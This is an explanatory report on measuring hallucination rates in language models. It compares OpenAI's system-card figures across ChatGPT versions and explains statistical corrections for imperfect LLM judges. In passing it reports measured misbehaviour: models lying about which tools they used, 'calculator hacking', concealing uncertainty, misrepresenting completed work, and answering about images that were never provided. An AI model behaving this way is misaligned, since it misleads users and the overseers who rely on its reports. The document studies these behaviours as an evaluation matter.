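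## ChatGPT from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra: comparing model versions

The experiments with clinical notes mostly kept one model and changed the prompt. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT can be used to compare models instead, because the company keeps replacing the model behind the product. Most of the figures appear in system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with new models. They are hard to compare across versions because OpenAI has changed what it tests.

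### The August 2025 rates

The percentage reductions quoted earlier from the GPT-5 card were measured on prompts representative of real ChatGPT use, with web browsing on. A grading model extracted the claims from each response and checked them on the web. A chart from OpenAI gives the underlying rates. The last row below is calculated from the others.

| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
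|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Wrong claims per response | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The number of correct claims matters because a model can lower both error rates by leaving out its riskiest claims, which also gives the user less information. gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking made about 6% fewer than o3.

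Shorter answers explain only part of the improvement. If GPT-4o had made as few claims as gpt-5-main without becoming more accurate, about 17.5% of its responses would have contained a major error instead of 20.6%, assuming errors are independent. The rate for gpt-5-main was 11.6%, so making fewer claims accounts for about a third of the difference. It accounts for about a sixth of the difference between o3 and gpt-5-thinking.

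### When the grader and the humans disagreed

Humans agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader was better at finding errors. That is plausible, since checking claims on the web takes patience, and RAGTruth's annotators also missed many errors. But OpenAI did not publish how many disagreements of each kind it found, or whether the inspectors knew which verdict was the grader's. If they knew, inspectors who expected the grader to be right might have sided with it in doubtful cases.

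The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with the rates in the table. The grader flagged at most 13% of any model's claims. If the humans checked a random sample of those models' claims, the 25% disagreement must include at least 12% that the humans flagged and the grader passed. That would mean either the grader missed many errors or the humans flagged many correct claims. More likely, OpenAI tested the grader on a sample with an unusually large share of flagged claims. This is a reasonable way to test a grader, but the 75% would then not describe its accuracy on ordinary claims.

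The humans judged only claims that the grader had extracted, so this check could not reveal errors in claims it overlooked.

The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates. Suppose the grader catches every error but wrongly flags 2% of correct claims from every model. The true rates would be about 2.6% for gpt-5-thinking and 10.9% for o3, a reduction of 77% instead of the measured 65%. False alarms that affect both models equally make the improvement look smaller. The comparison would be misleading if one model's writing style made the grader less likely to flag its claims.

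OpenAI's long-answer test on public prompts, mentioned earlier, supports the ranking. gpt-5-thinking did far better than o3 even though o3 graded the answers, so any bias towards its own would have narrowed the gap. OpenAI published the grading prompts for this test, so outsiders can repeat it, unlike the test on private conversations.

### A second set of figures for GPT-5

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) described a very similar test of GPT-5.2, using representative prompts and a grader with web access. OpenAI judged GPT-5.2 Thinking to be on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The table compares the August rates with those that the website Aigazine reported from the December card. The December rates were presumably also measured with browsing on.

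| | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, December card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two cards, GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims fell by three-quarters, but its share of responses with a major error rose by half. OpenAI uses the latest version of each older model for comparison, so the model may have changed a little. A better model would normally improve on both measures, though, so a change in the test is the more likely explanation.

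The grader probably called more errors major in December than in August, split responses into more claims, or did both. Different prompts could also have contributed. If no response had more than one major error, about one wrong claim in seven was major in August. If responses in December still averaged about 7.5 claims, nearly nine in ten wrong claims must have been major. If one in seven was still major, responses must have averaged about 47 claims.

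Comparing figures across the two cards leads to contradictory conclusions. From GPT-5 in August to GPT-5.2 in December, wrong claims fell by 82%, but responses with a major error rose by 21%. Within the December card, wrong claims fell by 27% and responses with a major error fell by 21%.

Multiplying the reductions within each system card is safer than directly comparing rates from different cards. The first method puts GPT-5.2's share of wrong claims 74% below o3's, while comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with o3's 12.7% gives 94%. But even the 74% figure assumes that a reduction would be the same with different prompts and a different grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns against comparing scores for disallowed content across cards because "policies, graders, datasets, and other measurement details evolve over time", and the same reasoning applies to hallucination rates.

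The size of the improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. According to AINews, OpenAI said at launch that GPT-5.2 Thinking gave responses with errors 30% less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking. But GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5, and Aigazine's figures imply that major errors fell by 34% compared with GPT-5.1 and 21% compared with GPT-5.

### Rates by subject and setting

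For GPT-5.2, OpenAI also used an LLM classifier to select prompts on five subjects: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. In each subject, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong with browsing on.

The 0.9% rate is per claim, so it isn't directly comparable to the 17% to 33% of answers that legal research tools hallucinated in 2024. If 0.9% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, about 17% of answers with 20 claims contain at least one error. The legal study also used hard questions and counted correct answers that cited the wrong authority as hallucinated.

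OpenAI singled out the results with browsing on as especially good, which suggests that the rates without it were higher. Many applications built on OpenAI's API don't give the model a browsing tool, so the rates under 1% don't apply to them.

A new version can improve in ordinary use but get much worse in a particular situation. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Deception here includes made-up facts and citations, but also other behaviour, such as false claims about which tools the model had used.

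OpenAI also asked questions about images that it had removed from the prompt. When the prompt required a strict output format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking answered anyway 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With more flexible formats, the rate rose from 34.1% to 54%. OpenAI says the new model prioritized following the format over reporting that the image was missing. A developer whose application reads numbers from uploaded charts would need to test for this, because the overall rate doesn't show it.

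### Comparing versions on the same prompts

A developer can avoid differences between tests by running the old and new versions on the same prompts, with the same grader and settings. This also makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard set of prompts affects both versions.

Suppose the old version makes a major error on 73 of 1,000 prompts and the new one on 58, roughly the December rates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Both versions fail on 40 prompts, only the old one fails on another 33, and only the new one fails on another 18. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

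$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of prompts, *b* is the number that only the old version gets wrong, and *c* is the number that only the new version gets wrong. Here it is 0.7 percentage points, so the improvement of 1.5 points is about twice the standard error. If each version had answered its own random sample of 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be 1.1 points, and the same improvement could easily be chance.

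Comparing real traffic before and after a release is less reliable, because users' questions change too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked various kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. The rate of the typical kind varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as new system prompts (the model's standing instructions). A lower rate in the month after a release is therefore weak evidence that the new model caused it.

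### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (May 2026) announced a new default model for ChatGPT. On high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, the model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. In difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims.

OpenAI gave no underlying rates, so the 52.5% could be a fall from 10% to 4.75% or from 1% to 0.475%. It also didn't give the number of correct claims per response, although it advertised shorter answers. If the percentages refer to the number of wrong claims, and the new model makes 20% fewer claims overall, the share of claims that are wrong fell by only 41% on the first set and 22% on the second.

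The hallucination sections of the GPT-5.6 card (July 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) use only conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. They measure whether the new response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged.

On these conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was also significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. Its advantage was greatest at settings that allow very little reasoning.

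Comparing models on flagged conversations takes fewer responses because errors are common in them. An evaluator needs about 6,700 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%, but only about 385 to detect the same relative reduction from 50% to 40%. It is also useful in itself to check whether a model repeats old errors, just as software developers test whether an old bug has returned.

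OpenAI warns that error rates on these user-flagged conversations are likely to be much higher than in production. The production rate cannot be calculated from them because OpenAI did not publish the share of all conversations that users flag or the error rate in the rest. FaithBench's disputed summaries have the same limitation.

Selecting conversations in which the old model failed can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose a company collects 100 such conversations. In 60 of them, the old model lacks some knowledge and will fail every time. The other 40 errors were bad luck, and the model would repeat only 10% of them if asked again. Running the old model again would therefore produce about 64 errors instead of 100.

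Suppose the new model is just as accurate overall but has different knowledge gaps. It shares only 30 of the old model's gaps and has a 10% chance of failing on each of the other 70 conversations. It would make about 37 errors, 42% fewer than the old model, because the sample leaves out the conversations where only the new model fails. OpenAI can reduce this bias by using conversations flagged in several earlier models, but any set built from older models' errors tends to favour the newest one.

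Users also flag only the errors they notice. A wrong sports score is easy to spot, but few people will check an invented detail in a long answer about tax law. Some users may flag a correct statement because they wrongly believe it is false. Unless OpenAI removed those cases, a model that repeated the correct statement could be counted as repeating an error.

### The GPT-6 Astra launch figures

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes a test of false claims about the model's own capabilities, such as promising to do something it can't, on which Astra was three times less likely to err than Sol. This may be the same test, since 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%. The 4.2% may therefore not be comparable with gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% from August 2025, because the capabilities test would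 not count factual errors such as a wrong treaty date.

The figures also changed on launch day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was therefore 66% lower than Sol's in one version and 79% lower in another.

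OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. That much variation would be minor for a score of 60%, but it is as large as Astra's whole hallucination rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card does not give the number of test items. The difference between 4.2% and 2% would be about four answers in a test with 200 items and 220 in a test with 10,000.

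OpenAI has released newer models since. In late November 2026, the recent updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included additions to the GPT-6 cards for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but no card for GPT-6.2.

### Forecasting rates by replaying conversations

OpenAI has also developed a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use before releasing it. The method, called deployment simulation, has four steps:

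1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. A grading model labels that reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
4. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

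Williams and colleagues tested the method on 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking. They revised the method after the model's release but finalized their forecasts before looking at the actual rates. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for four of the 20. "Calculator hacking" means that the model does arithmetic with its browser tool but gives the user the impression that it ran a web search.

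| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, even though the rate had more than tripled. The forecast for fabricated facts, the category closest to hallucination, was too low by a factor of 2.5. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of only 1.2.

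Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming no change. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product, which they expect to be able to reduce.

The rates for fabricated facts are much lower than OpenAI's other rates for the same models. GPT-5.2 Thinking fabricated facts in about 0.27% of replies, while 5.8% of its responses contained a major factual error according to the December card. One likely reason is that the graders for fabrication read the model's reasoning as well as its reply. They may therefore mainly catch cases where the reasoning shows that the model was making something up, and not count unintentional errors. Many ordinary conversations also contain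 few factual claims.

#### The forecast for GPT-5.6

For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol. To check the simulation's accuracy, it also replayed them with GPT-5.5 and compared the simulated rates with that model's real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.5 for misaligned behaviours, such as deceiving the user, and 1.2 for disallowed content. At the median error, a misaligned behaviour with a real rate of 100 per 100,000 would appear as 150 or 67 in the simulation.

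OpenAI therefore compared the two models' simulated rates with each other, rather than a simulated rate with a real one. If the simulation distorts both models' rates in the same way, the distortion cancels. By this comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI counted a change as significant if its *p* value was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing several behaviours. The earlier study covered nine misaligned behaviours. If OpenAI tested that many here, about one would appear significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

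OpenAI was not very concerned about the increases in the forecast. It explained that the rate of fabricated facts was very low and that the judge for this category was known to have lower precision, meaning more of its flags are false alarms. Low precision is a common problem with rare errors. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies contain fabricated facts, and the judge catches them all but also wrongly flags 200 sound replies. Only a third of its 300 flags are correct. If a new model halves the fabrications, the judge's count falls from 300 to 250, so a 50% improvement looks like 17%. An increase would also look smaller than it is, so low precision alone is not a reason to dismiss one. OpenAI could check whether the increase was real by having people label some of the flagged replies from both models.

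#### What the replayed conversations leave out

OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT use only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and applications built on the API. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how often a model misreads an uploaded document.

The simulation also can't measure errors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Because the new model writes only one reply per conversation, the simulation can't show whether the model would repeat an invented fact later or correct it when the user objects.

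Outsiders can try the same method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which were collected in 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. A company could replay recent conversations from its own application, if it has permission to use them, and the prompts would be closer to what its users ask. If it saved the documents retrieved for each question, it could give both versions the same source text, so that changes in the search results didn't affect the comparison.

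## Correcting an automated scorer with a human-labelled sample

An automated scorer can check every answer an application gives, but its mistakes affect the measured hallucination rate. People are usually more reliable, but most companies can pay them to check only a few hundred answers. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen a population with a cheap, imperfect test, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a way to correct for the test's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies that correction to LLM judges.

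### Why the share a judge flags is biased

An LLM judge flags some of the hallucinated answers and, by mistake, some of the sound ones. If *r* is the true hallucination rate, the share of answers it flags is

$$p = Se \cdot r + (1-Sp)(1-r)$$

where *Se* is its sensitivity and *Sp* is its specificity.

In Lee and colleagues' main example, restated for hallucinations, a judge flags 70% of hallucinated answers and passes 90% of sound ones. It therefore flags 10% of answers when none are hallucinated and only 40% when half are. The flagged share matches the true rate only at 25%, where missed hallucinations and false alarms cancel out. It is too high when the true rate is below 25% and too low when the true rate is above it. A 10-point fall in the true rate lowers the flagged share by only 6 points.

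Running the judge on more answers doesn't correct its errors, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the share the judge flags, not of the true hallucination rate. In simulations with 1,000 answers, the usual 95% interval around the flagged share almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the judge's errors happened to cancel.

### The correction formula

Collecting the terms that contain *r* turns the equation into *p* = (1 − *Sp*) + (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)*r*. Solving for *r* gives

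$$r = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the false alarms the judge would raise if every answer were sound, and dividing by the denominator scales up what is left. If the judge above flags 16% of answers, the corrected rate is (0.16 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 10%.

The formula uses sensitivity and specificity separately, so it can't be applied with only a single agreement figure, such as the 75% that OpenAI published for its ChatGPT grader. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags the same share of sound answers as of hallucinated ones, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in either estimate cause large errors in the corrected rate.

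### The confidence interval and the labelling budget

Sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of human labels, so the margin of error has to include their uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use this approximation:

$$\text{Var}(\hat r) \approx \frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-r)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{r^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of answers the judge scored, *m*₀ is the number of sound answers in the human-labelled sample, and *m*₁ is the number of hallucinated ones. Scoring more answers shrinks only the first term in the brackets. After a few thousand answers, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

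The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, with adjustments for small samples. The main adjustment adds two imaginary sound answers and two imaginary hallucinated ones to the labels, and counts the judge as right about one of each kind and wrong about the other. Without this adjustment, the calculation would treat a judge that made no mistakes on 20 labelled answers as perfect.

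Lee and colleagues tested the interval on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses. The interval contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but its average width was 18 to 27 percentage points, far too wide to track a hallucination rate of a few percent.

They also worked out how to divide the labels. For a fairly accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

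$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-Sp}{1-Se}}$$

The best split gives more labels to whichever kind of answer, sound or hallucinated, is more common or harder for the judge to classify. A pilot with about 10 answers of each kind gives rough estimates of the judge's sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*). If a judge flags 9% of answers and has a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 97%, the best split of 600 labels is about 471 sound answers and 129 hallucinated ones.

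Nobody knows which answers are hallucinated until someone has labelled them. If 8% of answers are hallucinated, finding 129 hallucinations requires labelling about 1,600 randomly chosen answers. Sampling only from answers the judge flagged would require far fewer labels, but every hallucination in that sample would be one the judge had flagged, so its measured sensitivity would be 100%.

### An invented example: sampling by the scorer's verdict

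The scorer's verdicts are available before any human labelling, so an evaluator can divide the answers into two strata (subgroups sampled separately), flagged and unflagged, and draw a random sample from each.

The numbers in this example are invented. An application gives 10,000 answers in a month, and a scorer flags 900 of them. People label 300 flagged answers and find 210 hallucinated (70%). They also label 300 unflagged answers and find 6 hallucinated (2%). Weighting each result by the size of its stratum gives

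$$0.09 \times 0.70 + 0.91 \times 0.02 = 0.0812$$

or 8.1%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.09^2 \times \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{300} + 0.91^2 \times \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{300}} \approx 0.0077$$

so the margin of error is about 1.5 points. Labelling 600 answers at random and ignoring the scorer would give a margin of 2.2 points.

The correction formula gives the same estimate. The scorer caught an estimated 630 hallucinated answers (70% of 900) and missed 182 (2% of 9,100), so its sensitivity is 630 out of 812, or 77.6%. It passed 8,918 of the 9,188 sound answers, so its specificity is 97.1%. Using unrounded values,

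$$\frac{0.0900 + 0.9706 - 1}{0.7759 + 0.9706 - 1} = 0.0812$$

The weighting is necessary because half of the 600 labelled answers came from the small flagged group. Without it, sensitivity would be 210 out of 216, or 97%, and specificity would be 294 out of 384, or 77%. With these values, the formula gives a hallucination rate of −20%.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses this kind of design to correct the hallucination rate measured by an LLM judge. The researchers oversampled the judge's rare verdicts for labelling, then weighted the labels by how common each verdict was.

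### Where the uncertainty comes from

In the example, about 90% of the estimate's variance comes from the unflagged answers. Their hallucination rate is low, but the estimate multiplies it by 0.91. The labellers found 6 hallucinations among these answers. If they had found 3, the overall estimate would be 7.2%, and if they had found 9, it would be 9.0%. A company that has people check only the flagged answers can measure how many flags are false alarms, but it can't estimate how many hallucinations the scorer missed, which is the largest source of uncertainty in its rate.

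The six unflagged hallucinations are also worth a second review. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of sound answers as hallucinated, about three of the six are probably false alarms, and the true rate is closer to 7.2%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that human errors like these bias the result no matter how many answers people label, unless the evaluator also estimates the human error rates and corrects for them.

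The margin is smallest when each stratum's share of the labels is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, a rule known as Neyman allocation. That product is 0.09 × √(0.70 × 0.30) = 0.041 for the flagged answers and 0.91 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.127 for the unflagged ones. The best split is therefore about 147 flagged answers and 453 unflagged ones, which cuts the margin to about 1.35 points. A simple random sample drawn without using the scorer would need nearly 1,600 labels to reach the same margin.

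The standard deviations are unknown in advance, so Choi and colleagues first estimate them from a pilot of 10 labels per stratum. In this example, the pilot would probably find no hallucinations among the 10 unflagged answers. The estimated standard deviation for that stratum would then be zero, and it would get no more labels even though it needs them most. To avoid this, Choi and colleagues add half an error and half a correct answer to each stratum's pilot counts. If the pilot finds 7 hallucinations among the flagged answers and none among the unflagged ones, their rule gives a final sample of about 114 flagged and 486 unflagged answers, and the margin is still only 1.36 points. Because the pilot results influence the later sample sizes, Choi and colleagues combine the two stages with a formula that keeps them separate instead of pooling the labels.

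They also tested how much the allocation of labels matters, using 8,000 multiple-choice answers from GPT-5.5, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, splitting them equally between the groups gave a typical error of 4.6 points. Splitting them in proportion to group size gave 2.5 points, and the ideal split gave 2.4. Most answers were in one or two groups, so an equal split put too many labels in the small ones. Proportional allocation is a safe default when an evaluator has not run a pilot.

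### Prediction-powered inference and ARES

Prediction-powered inference reaches a corrected rate without calculating sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average over all answers and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled ones, counting a hallucination as 1 and a sound answer as 0:

$$\hat r = \text{judge's average} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge)}$$

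In the invented example, the judge's average is 0.09. The difference is −1 for a false alarm, +1 for a missed hallucination and 0 otherwise. False alarms are 2.7% of all answers and misses are 1.82%, so the average difference is −0.0088 and the estimate is again 8.1%. The method also works for a judge that gives scores from 1 to 5, if people use the same scale.

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, applied the method to RAG systems in three steps:

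1. A language model writes questions and answers from the application's own documents, including deliberately wrong answers.
2. These examples train three small judges, one for each quality that Ragas originally scored: passage relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance.
3. The judges score each system's output, and prediction-powered inference corrects the averages with about 150 to 300 human labels.

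The researchers tested the faithfulness judge on two datasets with 200 human labels each. On conversations about Wikipedia topics, where the judge was right about only 62.5% of individual answers, ARES estimated that 47.8% of answers were faithful, compared with a true figure of 45.8%. On news summaries, it estimated 83.5%, compared with 85.9%. Using 200 random labels without any judge would have given standard errors of about 3.5 and 2.5 points, so both estimates were about as close as human labels alone would usually get. The correction therefore worked on both datasets, but these results don't show that the judge added much to the human labels.

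The evidence for the other two judges is better. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues scored real RAG systems, the 95% intervals averaged 7.4 points wide for passage relevance and 6.1 points for answer relevance, and contained the true value more than 95% of the time. But the judges did not transfer well to very different material. A judge trained on English questions ranked systems poorly when the task was in other languages, involved code, or required extracting names instead of passages.

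### Whether the judge saves any labels

The table compares ways of using 600 labels in the invented example, with the 9% flagged share treated as exact. "Weighted by verdict" means the weighted average used above.

| Labelled answers | Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 at random | human labels only | 2.2 points |
| 600 at random | correction formula | 2.2 points |
| 600 at random | prediction-powered inference | 1.7 points |
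| 600 at random | weighted by verdict | 1.5 points |
| 300 flagged, 300 unflagged | weighted by verdict | 1.5 points |
| 147 flagged, 453 unflagged | weighted by verdict | 1.35 points |

When the answers to label are chosen at random, the correction formula is no more precise than using the human labels alone, even though this judge is quite good. A random sample would contain 54 flagged answers on average, but might contain 45 or 65 by chance. The weighted average corrects for this variation because it uses the known share of flagged answers. The correction formula does so only if its sensitivity and specificity are calculated from labels weighted in the same way.

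*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ordering is general. For yes-or-no labels on a large random sample, prediction-powered inference beats the correction formula unless the judge is perfect. PPI++, a version that adjusts how much weight the judge gets, does better still. It matches the weighted average, which no standard method can beat.

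Lee and colleagues worked out when their formula beats using human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the formula is better only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 2%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be above 98%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

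Choi and colleagues found much the same when they had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even with ideal allocation, correcting the judge needed fewer human labels than random labelling in only 6 of 56 pairs of models on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but correcting it would have taken four times as many labels as random labelling. About 80% of GPT-5.5's answers were right, so a judge could reach high accuracy by marking nearly every answer correct.

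These results are about the correction formula, and a judge may still be useful. With enough labels, a weighted average is never less precise than using the labels alone, because a worthless judge just sorts the answers into two groups with the same hallucination rate. But a weak judge adds little. When Chen and colleagues labelled 10% of the votes on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, the best methods gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The 40 to 50 labels alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide.

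### When the labelled sample differs from live traffic

Each method assumes that something stays the same between the labelled answers and the answers whose rate the evaluator wants:

- The correction formula assumes the same sensitivity and specificity.
- Prediction-powered inference assumes the same average difference between human and judge.
- The weighted average assumes the same share of hallucinations among flagged answers, and the same share among unflagged ones.

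A random sample from the same traffic meets all three conditions, but labels from last month, a public benchmark or a different model may not. The table continues the invented example by applying last month's labels to two possible new months.

| | True rate | Correction formula | Prediction-powered inference | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations double, and the judge is as accurate as before | 16.2% | 16.2% | 14.2% | 12.2% |
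| Hallucinations stay the same, but specificity falls from 97% to 94% | 8.1% | 11.9% | 10.9% | 10.0% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula, despite its wider intervals, because it is the only one of the three methods that works when only the hallucination rate changes. However, it has the largest error if the judge becomes less accurate. A three-point fall in specificity, which could happen if users start asking about longer documents, looks like a 46% rise in hallucinations.

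A real change in traffic often has both effects, since questions that are harder for the application can also be harder for the judge. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style can affect a judge's error rates, and suggest correcting short and long answers separately, then combining the results. A company can only tell whether the judge's error rates have changed by labelling some of the new answers. This is easier for a company that labels 50 answers every week than for one that labels 2,600 once a year.

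### Breaking the rate down by model, prompt and task

An overall rate of 8.1% doesn't tell a developer whether a new prompt helped or which task needs work. To find out later, the application has to save the following with each answer:

- the exact model version, its effort setting, the prompt version and the version of the document index
- the user's input, the retrieved text and the answer, so that a person or a newer scorer can judge them again
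- the task, classified from the input alone, since a classifier that also read the answer might assign a different task after a change in the model's style
- the scorer's version, prompt, score and verdict
- the chance that the answer had of entering the labelled sample, which determines its weight
- any human label, with its severity and the name of the labeller

Splitting a labelled sample across several comparisons makes each estimate less precise. Two model versions, two prompt versions and three tasks make 12 combinations, or cells. Dividing 600 labels equally gives each cell 50, half of them on unflagged answers. If every cell resembles the invented example, its margin of error is about 5.2 points on a rate of 8.1%. In about 60% of cells, the labellers will find no hallucinations among the 25 unflagged answers. The simple standard error will then include no uncertainty from those answers,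 even though they are the least certain part of the estimate. Keeping the original margin of 1.5 points in every cell would take 7,200 labels.

Most developers don't need all 12 rates. Someone deciding between two prompts for one task can put the whole budget into those two cells.

#### Why the judge needs checking in each cell

Measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and using them everywhere saves labels, but it can make estimates less accurate than no correction at all. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice biology questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge and one shared set of human labels, the correction formula put Gemma 33 points lower, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points lower. The uncorrected judge put Gemma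 13 points lower.

The judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma, compared with 1.38 for Qwen, so no single correction could work for both. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 15 points. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when they are low or differ between models. Even on maths questions, where the judge's accuracy did not clearly differ between the two models, the shared correction produced a significant lead for Qwen when the two were practically tied.

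Prediction-powered inference has a similar problem. If two models share one labelled set, the method adds the same correction to both rates, so the estimated difference between them equals the difference between the judge's uncorrected rates.

A judge's errors vary by task too. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five faithfulness scorers on human-labelled datasets. On summaries of interviews, some scorers underestimated every system's hallucination rate, while others overestimated it. On RAGTruth, they overestimated the rates by amounts that varied widely between tasks.

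Godbole and Jia also found that scorers often miss unsupported claims worded much like the source, and wrongly flag supported claims that paraphrase it heavily. This is a particular problem when comparing prompts. A prompt that tells the model to stay close to the document's wording could lower the flagged share without preventing any hallucinations, because the scorer would miss more of them and wrongly flag fewer supported claims.

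### The catalogue study

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured hallucination rates in 12 cells, one for each combination of four models and three catalogues. For each of about 300 users per catalogue, each model saw 30 items the user had chosen before and recommended ten more, without seeing the catalogue. A recommendation counted as hallucinated if the catalogue didn't contain it, even if the product exists elsewhere.

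| | MovieLens (films) | Yelp (businesses) | Amazon Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |
| **Scorer's error rate** | 2.3% | 7.5% | 21.8% |

The catalogue mattered far more than the model. Ravikumar attributes this to film titles appearing many times in training data, while most toy listings appear almost nowhere outside shopping pages.

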